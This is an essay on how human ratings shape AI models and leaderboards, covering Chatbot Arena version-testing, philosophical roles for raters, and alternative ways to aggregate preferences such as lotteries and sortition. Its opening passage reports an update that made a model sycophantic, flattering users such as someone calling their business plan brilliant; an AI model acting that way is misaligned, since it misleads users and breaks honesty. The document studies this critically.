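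OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, but those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but good results with users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. Because user approval had helped both to train the model and to clear it for release, the trials were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

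Whatever their backgrounds, these users differed from contractors because they were rating replies to their own messages. Someone who wrote a business plan has more reason to enjoy reading that it is brilliant than a contractor does. OpenAI's explanation deserves more weight than outside guesses because the company knows how it trained the model. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

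### Tuning to Arena's voters

Arena's voters can influence a model even if its developer never trains on their votes, because the developer can submit several versions and release the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in a single month before it launched Llama 4. A few large companies could test many versions at once and keep unwanted scores private. This is like best-of-N sampling, but with voters choosing among whole models instead of a reward model choosing among answers.

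Some of the advantage is luck. If 27 equally good versions had scores that typically varied by 10 points through chance, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. The rest comes from real differences between the versions. If they vary in style, the one that best suits Arena's voters will probably win, and those voters may not resemble the people who later use the model.

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the version that the company releases, which it says stops companies from reporting their best test result. Willison (2025) objects in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that companies can still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores. Arena's reply answers part of the criticism. If Arena bases the published score on new votes, a version that was merely lucky will score lower the second time. But a version that voters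 really do prefer will keep its advantage, and a company that tests 27 versions has more chances to find one.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta released to the public was different from the emoji-filled one that ranked near the top of Arena.

Companies can also train on the data they collect from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. The researchers tested how much this data might help by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points against a fixed opponent.

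This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the effect. But it doesn't show that the model learned the voters' tastes. Slocum and colleagues describe ArenaHard as a set of 500 requests, mostly about programming, business and software, and they used an AI model as the judge. The trained model may have improved because its training data contained similar requests. Asking Arena's voters and a different group of people to compare the models would help separate the two explanations.

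Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that had complained to Arena about how rarely its models appeared. They recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Willison would like a note beside each top-ranked model listing how many versions its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

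## Whose judgments should count and how to combine them

Different raters reward different models, but that doesn't settle whose judgments ought to count. The answer depends on what the raters are for. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can play in training:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgment to thousands of cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves.
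- **Evidence.** Raters help designers find something out, either a fact (is this dose correct?) or a community's opinion (would most people find this joke offensive?).
- **Authority.** Raters are entitled to decide, much as a jury is, because they represent the public.

The raters' role matters most when designers disagree with them. If raters only stand in for the designers, the designers can overrule them. If the raters' judgments are evidence, designers have a reason to reconsider, though better evidence could outweigh it. If raters have authority, designers should give way even if they still think the raters are wrong.

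| Role | Whom to recruit | Disagreement between raters | Minority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Error, to be outvoted | No special claim |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise or experience | Usually error | Valuable when a group notices harms that others miss |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of the answer, so keep the percentages | Count in proportion to the group's size |
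| Authority | A random, representative sample | Legitimate, and settled by a fair rule such as majority vote | Count in proportion, perhaps with some guaranteed influence for small groups |

Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project is closer to evidence, since it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Arena polls people on which answers they like, so it fits evidence about opinion. Its chief executive has compared it to democracy, which suggests authority, but Coyne reserves that category for random or representative groups, and Arena's voters are self-selected.

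### Objections to each role

Extension lets a few people at a company decide how a system behaves for millions of users who never chose them. Coyne acknowledges this risk of elitism, but argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product communicates and remains clearly responsible for any harm if its raters were only following its wishes. These are good reasons to let a company choose its chatbot's tone, but weaker reasons to let it decide what the chatbot tells people about abortion.

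Raters' judgments can serve as evidence only if some fact would settle the question, so when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no such fact exists, more votes won't reveal a right answer. Even when there is a right answer, a majority is more reliable than a single rater only if raters are right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently. If 101 such raters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, but at 45% accuracy it is right only 16% of the time. *Style Over Substance* found that crowdworkers barely distinguished correct answers from badly wrong ones, which puts them close to the 50% threshold. A survey can at least establish what a community thinks, but a widely held opinion can still be a prejudice.

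Raters' authority is hardest to justify when nobody elected them and the company that recruited them also wrote the questions. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But an agency is usually established by law, whereas a company can dissolve its panel whenever it likes. The panel has real authority only if the company commits to accepting the result before knowing it. Majority voting also becomes harder to defend if the same minority loses every time.

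Coyne recommends choosing different raters for different kinds of judgment. Designers would settle tone, experts would check doses, and a sample of the community would say what is offensive. The public would decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. That last example is debatable because it would let a majority stop a chatbot from stating a plain fact.

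Leaderboards would also have to change to keep these judgments separate. A single vote for the better answer mixes a person's views on tone, offence and accuracy, so nobody can later count only the views of the people best placed to judge each one.

### Two groups and three results

Suppose a leaderboard has five models. Everyone under 55 ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and everyone 55 or older ranks them E, B, C, D, A. People under 55 cast 80% of the votes but make up 60% of the population.

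If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking follows the Borda count, shown here as average points per rater:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A, B, C |
| Census-weighted votes | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | B, A, C |

Weighting by the census puts B, everyone's second choice, in first place, although 60% of the population prefers A. It also moves E out of last place. But the top three models stay the same, and 40% of the population prefers E to all of them. That is more than a third, so the top three fails the local stability test that Haghtalab and colleagues propose. A pluralistic selection would replace C, which is nobody's favourite, with E, so that the three include everyone's favourite.

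The pluralistic selection also depends on the census weights. Older people are only 20% of the site's actual voters, too few for the rule to protect, so A, B and C would pass the test without the weights.

### A ranking with room for sizeable groups

Organisers may not know which groups matter. Haghtalab and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses only people's choices, so organisers don't have to ask anyone's age or ethnicity. It has a sample of users compare pairs of models, with some pairs chosen based on earlier answers. It selects models that suit many of these users, sets aside those who are now served well enough, and repeats the process for the rest. A large group whose tastes the first models didn't suit therefore has more influence over later selections. The algorithm still produces a single ranking.

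In the simulation based on Arena votes, two versions of this method passed the stability test at every list length, while Bradley-Terry's top four and top five sometimes failed. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker than these results. For a full ranking, it limits the share of people who prefer one excluded model to about 64 divided by the length of the list, which is 640% for a top ten and so rules nothing out. The version that did slightly better in the simulation has no comparable guarantee.

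The main drawback is the number of votes each person must cast, which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list to be protected. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes each. Organisers also can't run the method on votes they already have, because it chooses the pairs as votes come in. And it assumes that a person who prefers one model to another does so on every prompt.

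### A few rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing several rankings. They sorted Arena's votes by language, language family and type of task, and fitted a ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. Including the overall ranking, this produced 389 candidates. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 70%. They first pick the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on.

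Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users belong to one of five preference clusters.

The figures don't establish this, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it. Five sets of confident random guesses would cover about 97% of votes (1 − 0.5⁵). Rankings of up to 52 models based on as few as 50 votes also tend to be overconfident, and the researchers scored them partly on the votes used to fit them. A fairer test would assign each voter a ranking in advance, for example based on the language of the prompt, and measure how well it predicts new votes.

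Readers of such a leaderboard would also not know which ranking to use. Labels such as "Spanish, coding" would help only if the raters grouped under each label have similar preferences.

### Lotteries over models

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a game in which two players each pick a model. The payoff M(i, j) is the share of votes for model i minus the share for model j when raters compare the two. A player can also pick at random, choosing model i with probability p(i). The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities p that does best against the opponent's strongest reply q:

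maximise over p: the minimum over q of Σ p(i) · M(i, j) · q(j)

No single model or other mix of models beats this lottery on average. A model that beats every rival gets all the probability. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three models share the probability. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's share, so a company couldn't crowd out its rivals by entering the same model several times.

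The result can change abruptly with the mix of voters. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, voters who write in English prefer model 1 to both rivals and model 2 to model 3. Those who write in Spanish prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Each group holds each of its preferences by 80% to 20%. If 51% of the voters write in English, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% do, model 1 gets about half and model 3 gets nearly all the rest.

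A robust lottery reduces this risk by using the mix of models that does best in the worst case. Organisers set how much the groups' shares of the vote could change in that worst case. At the highest setting, the method chooses the mix that gives the best result for whichever group it serves worst. In this example, it would give model 1 two thirds of the probability and model 2 one third. That mix wins at least 40% of votes in either language against any opponent, while model 1 alone could win as little as 20%.

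On Arena's votes, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version, with groups defined by language, also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. As the robustness setting rose from lowest to highest, the gap between win rates on the votes used to build the lottery and those on held-out votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2.

In the five-model example with census weights, the ordinary lottery would always choose A, because 60% of people prefer it to every other model. The robust lottery would choose A half the time and E the other half. Neither would ever choose B, everyone's second choice, because each group prefers its own favourite. Robust lotteries are therefore better suited to a service that can offer several models than to an employer who must choose one for everybody.

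They also need a group label for every vote. A small group can influence the result as much as a large one, so with only about 10 Chinese votes for an average pair of models, chance results among Chinese voters could affect which models everyone gets.

### A ranking for each prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks models differently depending on the prompt. It gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a separate SQL ranking would require around a million votes overall.

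They instead took a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each AI model on the leaderboard. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models, so that the scores for a prompt would predict which answer won. Given a new prompt, the trained model estimates the whole ranking without running any of the ranked models. A company can combine the estimates for a sample of its own prompts into one ranking. In tests on Chinese and maths prompts, the combined ranking stabilised after 100 to 250 prompts.

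One version also uses "both are bad" votes. It includes an imaginary bad model with a fixed score, and the lower the two real models' scores are, the more likely voters are to reject both. This gives the zero point a meaning, which it lacks on the ordinary Bradley-Terry scale.

In January 2025 the researchers entered a system on Arena that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best. The top version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the best single model, Gemini-Exp-1206. At that gap, it would be expected to win about 54% of votes against that model, excluding ties. On LiveBench, a test with checkable answers, a version of the system also beat every model it could choose from, so the method can capture more than voters' taste in style.

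However, the method addresses only prompt effects, not rater effects, because the ranking depends only on the prompt. Two people who type the same request get the same ranking, even if one loves emojis and the other hates them. The training votes also come from Arena's public, so a hospital that submits its own prompts learns which answers Arena's voters would probably like, not which ones its doctors would.

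### Choosing raters by lot

Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply it to PRISM's ratings. They set targets for US adults on seven characteristics: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all the targets, within a margin, had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. Within those targets, the lottery maximises the selection chance of the rater least likely to be chosen.

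Their Hard Panel method draws one such panel and trains a model only on its members' preferences, counting each member equally. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone but weights each person by their chance of being drawn. In both methods, the number of comparisons a person supplied doesn't change how much they count.

To assess the results, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked the trained models' answers. For versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it gave these results:

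| Comparison | Share won by the first model |
|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's own US sample | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |

The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

Representativeness probably doesn't explain most of the Hard Panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, so both methods should have gained similar amounts if matching the population were the main benefit. But the Hard Panel finished 11.8 points above an even split, and the Soft Panel finished only 2.0 points above.

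The two methods also differed in how much data they used. The Hard Panel had about a tenth as much, so in the same number of training steps its model trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. When the researchers shortened its training as a check, the Hard Panel still came first. But they drew only one panel, which may have done well by chance, and they didn't compare it with a random panel of 145 people chosen without any targets. The Soft Panel's small gain may also have another cause, since the unweighted version gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

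The panel was also American only in its proportions. Just 56 of the 145 members lived in the United States.

Using GPT-5.2 as the judge again raises the question of whose preferences count. Its five rankings of each set of answers mostly agreed with one another, which shows that it was consistent but not that Americans would have agreed with it. It also wrote the questions, so its interpretation of the principles shaped both the questions and the rankings. The results show that GPT-5.2 judged the Hard Panel's answers to fit the principles better. Asking a representative sample of Americans to compare the same answers would show whether the public agrees.

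### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec to the same answers.

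People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with one another.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher caught concerns that the automated method missed, such as one about an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but couldn't read responses from a much larger crowd. The company then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

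In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about opinion but had no authority, because OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Coyne warns that a company can seem to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control. OpenAI is fairly open about this, describing the internal review and listing legitimacy among the study's limitations. It also had reasons for the review, since participants gave their own preferences on particular prompts and weren't asked to consider wider risks such as mass political persuasion.

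The study focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements among participants for later research, so a minority could take part without affecting the result. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, which lets others examine why people preferred one answer to another. That could show whether a minority wants something different or weighs the same considerations differently.

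### What the alternatives cost

Each method needs information that a simple vote count does not:

| Method | What organisers need | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Census weighting | Each rater's group, and population totals | One ranking |
| Pluralistic ranking | Many linked votes from each person | One ranking |
| Small set of rankings | A label for each vote, such as language | Several rankings |
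| Robust lottery | A group label for each vote | Probabilities for a few models |
| Prompt-dependent ranking | The text of the prompts, and a very large set of votes | A ranking for each prompt |
| Sortition | A detailed profile of each rater | A trained model |

Raters' ethnicity, religion and politics are sensitive information, and a leak could harm those who disclosed them. The people with most to fear may also be the least willing to answer, which would leave gaps in the groups that organisers want to include. A pluralistic ranking does not require these questions, but organisers must still be able to link each person's votes. Prompts can also reveal private information, such as a user's medical symptoms.

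Separate rankings for small groups require a lot of votes. At 3,000 to 5,000 votes per ranking, ranking models separately for 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity would take 90,000 to 150,000 votes if they were spread evenly across the groups. A group that casts 1% of a site's votes would get a stable ranking only after the site had collected 300,000 to 500,000 votes. Partial pooling reduces these numbers, but it makes the group's ranking look more like everyone else's.

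Someone must also choose the target population, the people the raters should represent. In the five-model example, A leads if younger people make up more than three quarters of that population, and B leads if they make up less. Matching current users would preserve any existing imbalance among them, and matching a country's adults makes little sense for a tool that only programmers use. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's survey lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The raters' role narrows the choice. If they are evidence of what customers want, the target is the customers. If they have authority, everyone the system affects, including a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot, has a claim to be included.

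A single ranking has practical advantages. A buyer can read it in a few seconds, and everyone can see which model came first. Several rankings let companies choose which one to advertise. If 20 equally good models appeared in 30 separate rankings and chance alone decided the order, any given model would have a 79% chance of coming first in at least one.
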